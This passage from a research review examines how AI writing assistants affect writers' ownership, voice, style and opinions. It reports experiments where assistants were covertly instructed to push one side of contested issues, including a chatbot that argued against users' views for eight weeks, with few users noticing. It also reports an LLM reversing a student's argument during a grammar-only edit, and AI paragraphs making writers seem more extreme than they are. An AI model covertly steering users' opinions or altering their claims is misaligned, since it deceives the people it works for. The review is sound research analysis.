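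That figure averages over all three tasks, including the email, which involved no AI and so should show no effect of personalisation. The difference in ownership between writers with and without personalisation was 0.10 for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter, and only the last was statistically significant. Writers without personalisation rated their ownership of the cover letter 1.23 points lower than their ownership of the email, while for writers with it the gap was 0.47. Personalisation may also increase ownership of proposals, but this study cannot establish that.

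AI suggestions can match a writer's style without having the right voice. One participant's writing sample was a short story about the joy of gardening, and the resulting cover letter described the success of a software project as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". Suggestions without personalisation tended towards stock phrases about innovation and the company's vision. Writers could reject either kind, but they accepted the personalised ones more often.

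Qin and colleagues found that personalising an AI's help reduced writers' sense of ownership. Their 46 participants read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of a question, such as whether social media is good for society, and wrote an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words with help from GPT-4.1. For the personalised group, the AI drew only on the passages each participant had highlighted while reading. For the other group, it drew on both articles in full. The personalised group highlighted more and read for longer, but then edited less, kept more of the AI's text, reported less autonomy and ownership, and gave themselves less credit.

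Qin and colleagues explain this by saying that people who knew the AI would use their highlights began to mark passages to give it material rather than to work out what they thought. In the other group, participants who highlighted more also tended to revise more and feel more ownership, which suggests that their reading had prepared them to write. With only 46 people, the estimates must be rough, and since everyone had AI, the study can't show how either group would have felt writing alone.

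An earlier study by Draxler and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *It's OK Because* (2026), found that people felt more ownership when they had influenced the AI's output, but that personalising the AI made no significant difference. The studies personalised different things. Zhang and colleagues adapted the sound of single sentences that writers inserted into their own drafts, whereas Qin and colleagues adapted the evidence behind longer passages. A likely explanation for the conflicting results is that a familiar style makes it easier for writers to accept borrowed sentences as their own, but does little to increase ownership when they have left the argument to the AI. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of personalisation on the same task.

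### Authenticity and "love"

Ownership scales do not directly measure voice, the sense that a text expresses the person who wrote it. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, came closer by asking how authentic people had felt while creating. Each of 651 adults in the United States and Britain described one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then rated both. About a quarter of the works in the first two studies were pieces of writing, and visual art was slightly more common. Some items described inauthenticity, such as one about wearing a "false-face", so the researchers reversed those scores before averaging.

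In each of the three studies, authenticity averaged about 6.2 out of 7 for work participants made alone, compared with 4.95, 4.97 and 5.30 for work made with AI. Participants also felt more guilt and shame about the AI-assisted work, though the average ratings for both were close to the bottom of the scale.

Carson and colleagues proposed that love explains the gap in authenticity. They borrowed the idea from research on handmade goods, which found that buyers think these goods contain the maker's love. They asked creators whether the statement "It contains love" was true of their own work. In the second study, the love score averaged 5.60 for work made alone and 3.92 for work made with AI. People with a larger gap in love also tended to have a larger gap in authenticity, and in a statistical model the love gap accounted for about 55 per cent of the authenticity gap. Effort, quality, uniqueness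 and monetary value explained much less.

This kind of analysis cannot show that losing love makes people feel less authentic, because each participant rated both in one sitting and a low opinion of the work could have lowered both scores. Carson and colleagues tried to test the causal claim in the third study. Before rating the work they had made alone, half the participants read a passage about the passion that goes into creative work, and the other half read one about how routine it can be. Neither passage significantly changed the love ratings, so the study did not settle whether the claim is true.

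A larger weakness is that all three studies ask people to recall past work, in which they decided for themselves when to use AI. They may have used it for projects they already cared less about. In the second study, 59 participants chose a craft or hobby project as the work they had made alone, but only 25 did so for the work made with AI. Carson and colleagues chose recall deliberately, because they doubted that anyone would feel love for an essay written to order in an experiment. That is a fair point, and it leaves researchers to choose between artificial tasks with random assignment and real work without it.

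Carson and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.13 between how central the AI had been and how authentic people felt. The link would probably be stronger if the AI's contribution were what made people feel less authentic. They conclude that almost any use of AI is enough to reduce the feeling. Another possibility is that participants' ratings partly reflected how they felt about the idea of AI. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people judged identical slogans more harshly when a label said that AI had made them, and found the task less meaningful, although they had not worked with an AI themselves.

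### Felt ownership and actual contribution

Ownership ratings are therefore a poor guide to what the writer supplied and what the AI supplied. Writers can give low ratings even when the ideas are their own. In Qin and colleagues' study, the personalised group chose the evidence for their essays passage by passage, yet felt less like authors than people who left the selection to the AI. Writers also differ in which part of a text they count as theirs. According to Reza and colleagues, those writing to explain something see the ideas and the plan as their main contribution, while those writing for style and voice want more control over wording and revision. A grant writer whose English the AI has polished may still feel that the application is hers, whereas a memoirist might not after the same amount of polishing. If a questionnaire asks only about "the text", each writer has to decide which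 part of the work the question covers.

Ownership scores probably reflect effort in part. *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?*, a study of AI-assisted copywriting, found a correlation of 0.40 between ownership and time spent on the task. Effort and contribution usually go together, but a novice who spends an hour rearranging AI-generated text may contribute less than an experienced copywriter who finds the right line in two minutes.

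High ownership scores can also mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' study, personalisation raised writers' sense of ownership while also raising the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points. Joshi and Vogel found that requiring longer prompts recovers some of the lost ownership. Longer prompts may contain more of the writer's ideas, or they may only take longer to type, and ownership scores can't be used to tell which. Other researchers have found that some writers felt in control while an AI's suggestions steered them, and that some preferred the AI's version of their own opinion.

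Draxler and colleagues used the term "AI ghostwriter effect" to describe participants who did not feel that an AI's text was theirs but still declared themselves its authors. Bylines, feelings of ownership and word counts can therefore lead to different conclusions about who wrote a text. *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of story writing, found that people felt less ownership when more of the story was AI text, but the correlations were weak. The paper calls for better measures that separate the components of ownership.

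### Whether the feeling matters

One reason to care about output is that someone reading a leaflet about a medicine wants it to be clear and correct, and gains nothing from the writer's sense of authorship. In Gero and colleagues' study, essays improved as the AI contributed more, so protecting writers' sense of ownership would have meant giving readers worse essays. Losing that sense of ownership also does not necessarily affect what people do. In the copywriting study, people who worked with AI felt less strongly that they had earned their pay, but the researchers detected no change in how they spent it, although the sums were small.

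Writers seem willing to give up some pay for AI help. In an early experiment, reported in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) offered 379 people a choice between two jobs. One paid 3 dollars to write a short essay or story alone. The other paid a random amount between 1.50 and 4.50 dollars to write it with ChatGPT, which either polished the participant's text or produced the first draft. From how often people accepted each amount, the researchers estimated the pay at which the two jobs were equally attractive. People would give up 0.85 dollars on average, or 28 per cent of the 3-dollar fee, for a ChatGPT draft. They valued editing help less, and people confident in their own writing generally put a lower price on the AI.

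The participants who worked from a ChatGPT draft were less satisfied with the result as a way of expressing themselves, and less willing to take responsibility for problems such as misinformation. Li and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between the price people put on the help and what it was worth to them. The mismatch is understandable, because participants set their price after a two-minute video and before writing anything. People would also understandably give up self-expression for little money in a small paid task for strangers, but they might want to be paid to accept help with a wedding speech. Because participants chose which job to take, those who accepted the AI's help may also have differed from those who refused it.

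Ownership matters in itself when the writing is part of what the person wants to do. *The convergence paradox* treats authorship as a lasting source of meaning in work, and meaning is associated with motivation and well-being. An amateur novelist has not clearly gained anything from a better novel that feels like somebody else's. Employees also have an interest in feeling that the writing is theirs, because they spend much of their lives on the work, even if their employer would rather have a faster draft.

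The finding on responsibility also gives readers a reason to care about ownership. If the grant writer does not feel that the application is hers, she may be less inclined to check its figures or answer for them when the foundation asks. A low ownership score would then be a useful warning about accuracy, but Li and colleagues asked people how responsible they felt and did not test whether they checked less.

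## Comparing assisted text with what the writer would have written

A writer can feel that a text is hers even if she would not have made its argument herself. If an AI changes the focus of the literacy charity's application from the pleasure of reading to the chance of a job, and the grant writer approves the draft, a questionnaire about ownership will probably not detect the change. Detecting it requires a baseline, and the natural one is the counterfactual text, which is what the same writer wrote, or would have written, without AI.

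Researchers cannot observe what the same person would write both with and without AI under identical conditions, because a writer cannot unread the AI's draft. They usually compare assisted writers with a randomly chosen control group that answers the same question without AI. This comparison shows the average effect of assistance, but not which writers would have argued something else without it.

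Researchers can also collect an unassisted version from the same person. This allows a comparison for each writer, but someone who has already written the piece has had to decide what they think, and may judge the AI's version differently from someone who hasn't. Another option is to give an LLM a first draft written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and compare the result with the author's own second draft. In that case, though, the author isn't there to reject changes they dislike.

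### Measuring the distance between two texts

Reading both versions of each essay side by side is impractical for thousands of essays, so most researchers compare them using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so "the class was cancelled" should be closer to "the lesson did not take place" than to "the soup was cold".

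Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. To plot the embeddings, researchers reduce them to two dimensions, often with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts differ most. Two texts that look close on the plot may still differ in a direction that the reduction removed.

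Which texts get similar embeddings depends on how developers trained the model. A general model's embeddings strongly reflect subject matter, so opinion pieces for and against self-driving cars have similar embeddings. Other models learn from texts grouped by author, and their embeddings mainly reflect style.

### Heavy and light users

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to a control group that wrote without an LLM and 55 to a group that could use a GPT-4o mini chat window however they liked. Before analysing the essays, they split the second group by how much people had relied on the LLM. The 28 light users reported that it had generated less than 40 per cent of their text, and their chat transcripts supported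 this. The others were heavy users.

GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral, and classed heavy users' essays as neutral 68.9 per cent more often than the control group's. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 control essays had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns, a sign that they left personal experience out of the argument. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied as the control group and reported struggling just as much. Light users resembled the control group, both in their ratings and in where their essays fell on the embedding map.

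The experiment randomly assigned access to the LLM, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money might rely heavily on the LLM and write a neutral essay, but might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing heavy users with the control group therefore cannot, by itself, show that heavy use made the essays neutral.

Random assignment supports comparing all 55 people who had the LLM with all 45 who did not. If the LLM had changed nothing and people had merely sorted themselves into heavy and light users, light users would have felt their essays were more in their own voice than the control group did, by about as much as heavy users felt theirs were less so. They did not, so the LLM very likely caused the loss of voice. The evidence on neutrality is weaker. If light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 people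 would be only about a third, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100.

The light users' results are reassuring about asking an LLM for information or criticism, though people who choose to use it that way may already have firm views. The category was also broad enough to include someone who pasted in a draft, asked how to make it clearer, and submitted an essay whose first two sentences were copied word for word from the LLM.

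### Essays from before ChatGPT

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of choice. In 2021, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each first draft therefore has one human revision and several LLM revisions.

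The students' revisions moved the essays a short distance on the embedding map, in many directions. When the researchers asked LLMs for a general revision, the essays moved much further and mostly in the same direction, whichever company had made the model. They ended up in a region of the map that no human essay occupied.

The LLMs also changed the vocabulary more than students did. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts, and runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. Students' second drafts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against their first drafts. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. The LLMs cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent, while students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

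Some changes reversed what the student had argued. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though the new comparison supports the opposite conclusion.

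Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that LLMs shift an essay's meaning even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. Their evidence on minimal edits is weaker than this suggests, because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which few copy-editors would read as a request for light edits. The grammar prompt was a fair test, but its effects were much smaller. Measured with one embedding model, grammar edits by two of the LLMs moved the essays by 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.2 to 0.35 for the "minimal" prompt.

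When measured with a second embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by only about 0.01 if the LLM did not have the expert's comments, and by 0.03 to 0.04 if it did. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to fix the grammar. Grammar correction can change a text's meaning, as the example shows, but on average it changes the text far less than a rewrite does.

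The students' own revisions may also be an imperfect baseline. Students revising an essay for a study may change little because revising is tedious, rather than because they are satisfied with the first draft. Abdulhai and colleagues think an LLM should produce what the person would have written had they invested the time and effort. A hurried second draft falls short of that standard, so some of the distance between the students' revisions and the LLMs' may come from the students' limited effort.

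Even so, LLMs seem to edit heavily in other work too. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared people and LLMs revising draft translations. The human editor changed 52 per cent of the segments, while the LLMs changed 87 to 99 per cent.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed by detection software as human and one classed as LLM-generated. The LLM reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. About 6 per cent of them listed lack of clarity as a weakness, compared with 14 per cent of the human reviews. The comparison is between different reviewers of the same paper, and those who use an LLM to write their reviews may be less attentive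 or more lenient to begin with, so the gap is only a rough guide to what they would have written themselves.

### What readers infer about the author

Unlike the students of 2021, the writers in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Röttger and colleagues, could reject an LLM's changes. For each of three political proposals, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion.

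Writers changed the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time, usually by a few words. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases, and in 52 per cent of those, or about a third of all the paragraphs, they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience cannot explain the preference, since they had already written their own paragraphs.

More than 10,000 other people then rated both versions on 29 characteristics, without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out the AI paragraphs that writers liked less than their own. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and their writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high for the AI-assisted paragraphs.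 The odds were 4.4 times as high for a higher income bracket and 4.1 times as high for being taken for a native speaker of English.

The size of the shift depended on what the AI had to work with. Averaged over the 20 characteristics that readers rated on 100-point scales, the shift was 10.5 points when the AI saw only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it saw the bullet points. When the AI started from the writer's full paragraph, the average was 6.0 if it was told to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. Bullet points were hardly better than a single number at keeping the writer's own impression intact. An outline includes the writer's reasons but not how strongly the writer holds them. Gero and colleagues likewise found that drafts written from people's outlines still brought in many of the AI's ideas.

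These shifts affected readers' behavior and opinions. In a follow-up with 802 new readers, each received 20 pence and chose how much to send to a paragraph's author, knowing that the amount would triple and the author could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another follow-up, with nearly 8,000 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs changed opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale.

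Both advantages were largest where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the author. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself is responsible. But they also found that AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so a simpler explanation may be that these paragraphs were the easiest to beat.

### Attempts to reduce the distortion

Röttger and colleagues asked writers which changes they would accept. The writers welcomed seeming clearer (80.8 out of 100) but did not want to seem more politically extreme (35.0). Yet they approved paragraphs that had this effect. They might not have known about it, so the researchers tested warnings on 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two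 versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

The researchers then added a 113-word instruction telling the AI to preserve the writer's position. The paragraphs still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, a difference small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that bullet points don't show the AI how forcefully the writer would have made the case.

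A third method worked better because it tried to predict what the writer would have written. Röttger and colleagues trained one model on the readers' ratings to predict how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and another to predict, from the bullet points alone, how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The AI then produced several candidates for each writer, and the software picked the one whose predicted score was closest to the writer's. This reranking cut the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4.

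This selection also made the AI's paragraphs less popular with writers, who strictly preferred them to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent. Writers had liked how confident, clear and knowledgeable the ordinary AI paragraphs made them seem, and the selected paragraphs did this less. Readers who find an author extreme also tend to find that author confident and clear, so making an author seem less extreme also makes them seem less confident and clear. A company that wants people to keep using its tool therefore has little commercial reason to make it more faithful to the writer.

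### When many writers use the same tools

AI can also make writers seem more alike. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, readers' impressions of AI-assisted writers varied less on 22 of the 29 characteristics. Writers who had seemed unsure of themselves gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than three. The unsure writers may have welcomed the help, but readers became less able to tell strong convictions from weak ones.

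*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is an early experiment on this trade-off. Doshi and Hauser offered some short story writers ideas from an LLM. Evaluators found those writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the greatest gains among the less creative writers. But the stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI's ideas but everyone ends up with a narrower range of stories. A foundation reading two hundred grant applications could face the same problem without any single applicant noticing.

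*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius et al., 2026) suggests that the narrowing depends on how people get AI help. In the experiment, people were asked to write an argumentative and a creative essay in about five minutes each. Some had no AI, and others received comments of up to 50 words at a time from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The rest had both models at once, each with its own speciality, such as imagination or structure. Another LLM extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers calculated the average similarity between different people's points.

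That similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one LLM and 0.737 with two. The difference between one LLM and none was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). GPT-5.2 rated the essays' quality higher with LLM help, by 0.33 points out of 5 with one LLM and 0.23 with two. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two LLMs.

The evidence that a second LLM restores variety is still tentative. The direct comparison between one and two LLMs fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is unclear whether readers would notice a difference of about 0.01 in similarity. Kumar and colleagues gave the people with two LLMs two different models with specialised roles, so a single LLM instructed to switch between roles might do as well. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, probably because many of the others were automated accounts.

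Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for the same narrowing on a much larger scale, in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Most of the texts were Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, dating from 2018 onwards. The researchers scored each text's complexity using measures such as vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of each month's scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

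After ChatGPT's release, variance trended downwards in all three collections. The timing is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but many other things changed in those years, and variance among the abstracts was already falling before the release. The amount of AI-written text in a month helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news articles.

The study's best-known figure, a fall of 21 to 50 per cent in variance, comes from a cleaner test on far fewer texts. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them under plain instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Variance is a squared measure, so the standard deviation fell by 11 to 29 per cent. Most combinations of model and instruction reduced the variance. It rose slightly when Llama 3 corrected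 the grammar of abstracts, though that could be chance.

Rewriting also removed clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess personal characteristics from people's writing, then tested it on LLM versions of the same texts. For speeches by members of the US Congress, the software's accuracy score for the speaker's age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, just above the 0.24 expected from random guessing. It also became more likely to mistake speakers for older, male or Democratic. The software had learned only from the original speeches, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar style of the rewrites. Sourati and colleagues note that losing these clues could protect people from surveillance, but could also hide signs of depression that a clinician might otherwise notice.

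### Whether the content survives

Sourati and colleagues conclude that LLMs keep the core content of a text while making its style more uniform. A SCIMEX press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), reported that styles were converging "without changing the overall meaning". Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that LLMs do change the meaning. Both teams relied on embeddings, so their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

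The evidence for preserved content is that 87 per cent of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit stories for similarity, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the OpenAI embedding model they used tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated texts. Two embeddings of length 1 with similarity *s* lie √(2(1 − *s*)) apart, which is about 0.32 when *s* is 0.95. The shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as large were between 0.2 and 0.35. They used other embedding models, so the distances are not exactly comparable, but the two teams may have been describing changes of similar size in different words.

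The two studies also chose different baselines, so their findings can both be true of the same essay. Sourati and colleagues compared the rewritten text with the original and found that it was still close. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the LLM had moved the text further than its author would have.

The tasks also differed, which probably matters more. Sourati and colleagues asked LLMs to polish finished texts. Abdulhai and colleagues mostly asked them to revise an essay in response to an expert's criticism, expand it, or complete it from the first paragraph, all of which require new content. When they asked only for grammar corrections and gave no comments, their essays barely changed either.

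The kind of text also affects the result. Sourati and colleagues give the example of a story in which someone is strapped to a chair. In twelve rewritten versions, the straps still squeak and the captive can still twist from side to side, so a reader would probably agree that the content is intact. An argument is easier to distort, because its conclusion can depend on which of two things outweighs the other. Reversing that comparison, as Claude Haiku did, leaves nearly every word in place and would hardly change an embedding. Röttger and colleagues' readers also noticed changes when the AI was given the writer's whole paragraph and only had to rewrite it. LLM polishing therefore usually preserves the subject and most of the facts, but it is less reliable at preserving the direction and strength of the writer's claims.

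### Whether AI gets closer to what the writer meant

These comparisons treat the unassisted text as the standard, but people often write a poor version of what they mean. If someone with a firm opinion sounds unsure because their prose is clumsy, an AI that makes them sound confident has corrected a mistake. Writers working in a second language have an especially strong claim to this kind of help, and calling it "distortion" is harsh.

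Some of the evidence supports this reply. Writers often said that the AI's version reflected their opinion better, and it is hard to tell people they have misjudged their own opinions. AI also changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weakest. But better expression cannot explain everything that Röttger and colleagues found. Clearer prose should not make an author seem richer unless readers treat fluency as a sign of wealth, in which case it misleads them about many authors. Writers also objected to seeming more extreme, which they would have had little reason to do if the AI were only revealing how extreme they were. Reading the AI's version may also have produced some of their agreement with it, since AI suggestions can shift opinions.

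An experiment on personal style shows how hard it is to decide who is right. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people writing texts where sounding like themselves mattered, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. For some texts, participants supplied the details, an LLM wrote a draft, and they edited it to match their style. They wrote others alone to provide a sample of their own style. The researchers then used an embedding model trained to recognise authors to measure how similar the texts were.

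People's edits made the drafts sound more like themselves, not just more human. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut a flowery tribute in a eulogy down to "an amazing man". The edited drafts were still closer in style to LLM text than to the writers' own unassisted texts, and different people's edited drafts resembled one another more than their unassisted texts did. But the writers rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as what they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather work this way in future.

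Baumler and colleagues leave open whether the writers overlooked traces of the LLM or the software counted features that the writers do not regard as part of their style. They also had to compare each person's edited drafts with unassisted texts written for other occasions. A wedding vow and an apology differ in style even when the same person writes both, so this comparison probably made the edited drafts look less like their authors' own writing than they were. Someone who has known the writer for years might be a better judge than either the writer or the software, but the study did not include readers.

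Opinions are easier to check, because writers can state them in advance. Röttger and colleagues' writers rated their agreement with each proposal before writing, but the main analysis compares how readers saw the two paragraphs and doesn't measure how close each came to that rating. A direct test of the reply would ask readers to estimate the writer's rating from each paragraph and see which estimate was closer. If it was the one from the AI's paragraph, the 4.5 points of extra extremity would be an improvement in accuracy.

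Even that test assumes that the writer had a settled view before starting, which is reasonable for someone writing a proposal on compulsory vaccination after years of arguing about it. But McCloskey argued that authors often find out what they think by writing. A grant writer who has not yet decided why the reading classes matter has no prior opinion to compare with the AI's draft, and if she accepts that draft, she may never form one of her own.

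## Logs of writing sessions

Comparing finished texts can show that AI changed an argument, but not when. Suppose the grant writer types "Our evening classes help adults", pauses, and accepts the tool's suggestion, "find better jobs". She then spends the next paragraph on employment. A reader could not tell whether she had planned that paragraph before she sat down. A session log, which is a timed record of the writer's keystrokes, the suggestions that appeared and what she did with them, would separate the two cases. It shows what she wrote before and after the suggestion.

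### What a log records

Before 2022, most logs of writing sessions were by-products of single studies. Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) published *CoAuthor*, a large collection of logs for others to analyse. It records 63 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, writing 830 short stories and 615 essays with GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. A writer who wanted help pressed a key and chose from five suggested continuations.

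The software saved the type of event, the time and the current text each time a writer typed or deleted something, moved the cursor, or requested, accepted or dismissed a suggestion. Anyone can replay a whole session from these records. Other studies have since reused the data, including *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), which examines how writing with AI unfolds over time.

On average, writers typed 72.6 per cent of the final text, and they accepted a suggestion 72.3 per cent of the time when they asked for one. Lee and colleagues had told them to write with the system, so neither figure predicts what people would do without that instruction.

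The share of words that each contributed also doesn't measure who came up with the ideas. In one story, a shapeshifter plans to win over a woman by getting close to her at her clinic. GPT-3 suggested a sentence in which she sees a Dr. John for her asthma, and the writer then typed a plot in which the shapeshifter takes a job at the clinic and fills in while Dr. John is on holiday. A word count would attribute those later sentences to the writer, but the log shows that GPT-3 introduced Dr. John, on whom they depend.

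To estimate how often GPT-3 contributed new ideas, Lee and colleagues searched the accepted suggestions for names that had not yet appeared in the text. In stories, 13 per cent of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused a fifth of those names. In essays the figures were 7 and 14 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this method undercounts GPT-3's influence, because most ideas, such as "find better jobs", don't contain names.

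They also measured how evenly the writer and GPT-3 took turns. If a writer typed *h* separate stretches of text and accepted *m* suggestions, the equality score is 1 − |*h* − *m*| / (*h* + *m*). Someone who typed nine stretches and accepted three suggestions would score 0.5. Scores varied widely between writers but much less between topics, so the writer seems to matter more than the topic. The measure ignores length, so typing three words and accepting a full sentence counts as an even exchange.

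### Suggestions that favour one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) used logs in an experiment on whether a writing assistant can change writers' opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 adults in the United States replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw GPT-3's suggestions for how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, GPT-3 had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and in the other, why it is bad. The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence because GPT-3 otherwise tended to go along with writers who held the opposite view.

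Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and bad in 38 per cent. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

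According to the logs, the paid participants typed 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from GPT-3. A quarter accepted none of its suggestions. The effect on the text was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, so haste explains some of it, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

Few participants noticed that the suggestions favoured one side. When the assistant opposed their view, 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent when it supported their view. This comparison is less reliable than one between the randomly assigned groups, because participants reported their prior views only after writing, and the suggestions had slightly influenced those answers. Jakesch and colleagues waited to ask because they didn't want people to commit to a position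 before writing.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University extended the experiment to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, with more than 2,500 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among people who accepted no suggestions. It is hard to explain this by who was in that group, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 study accepted less of its text. Those who accept nothing therefore probably include many opponents, who would normally end up further from the AI's position.

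The new experiments also help explain why suggestions change writers' opinions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so reading the arguments cannot be the whole explanation. Naaman told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not help. Röttger and colleagues' warnings about extreme-sounding paragraphs had also failed.

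A laboratory task has everyone write about the chosen issue and asks for their opinion minutes later, conditions that favour finding an influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved others by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned.

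That experiment involved chatting rather than writing. A person writing an essay on the death penalty has already chosen the subject, so an assistant can influence their opinion without the topic first having to come up in conversation. But most emails and reports don't involve such contested issues, so the effect of writing tools on people's opinions in an ordinary month is probably much smaller than the laboratory results suggest. Their effect on what someone writes about a contested issue could still be as large as in the laboratory.

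### Following a topic from suggestion to essay

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) used the 2023 logs to study how suggestions get into essays. They removed incomplete and unusual sessions, leaving 1,291, of which 462 were by people writing alone. Because Jakesch and colleagues had collected these same sessions, the study reanalyzes the original experiment and doesn't replicate it.

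To build a list of topics, the researchers split 30 per cent of the text into sentences and had GPT-3.5 Turbo propose up to three topics for each. Software grouped the several thousand proposals into 40 clusters, and two researchers merged and split these by hand until they had 20 topics. For example, they combined "anxiety" and "depression" into "mental health".

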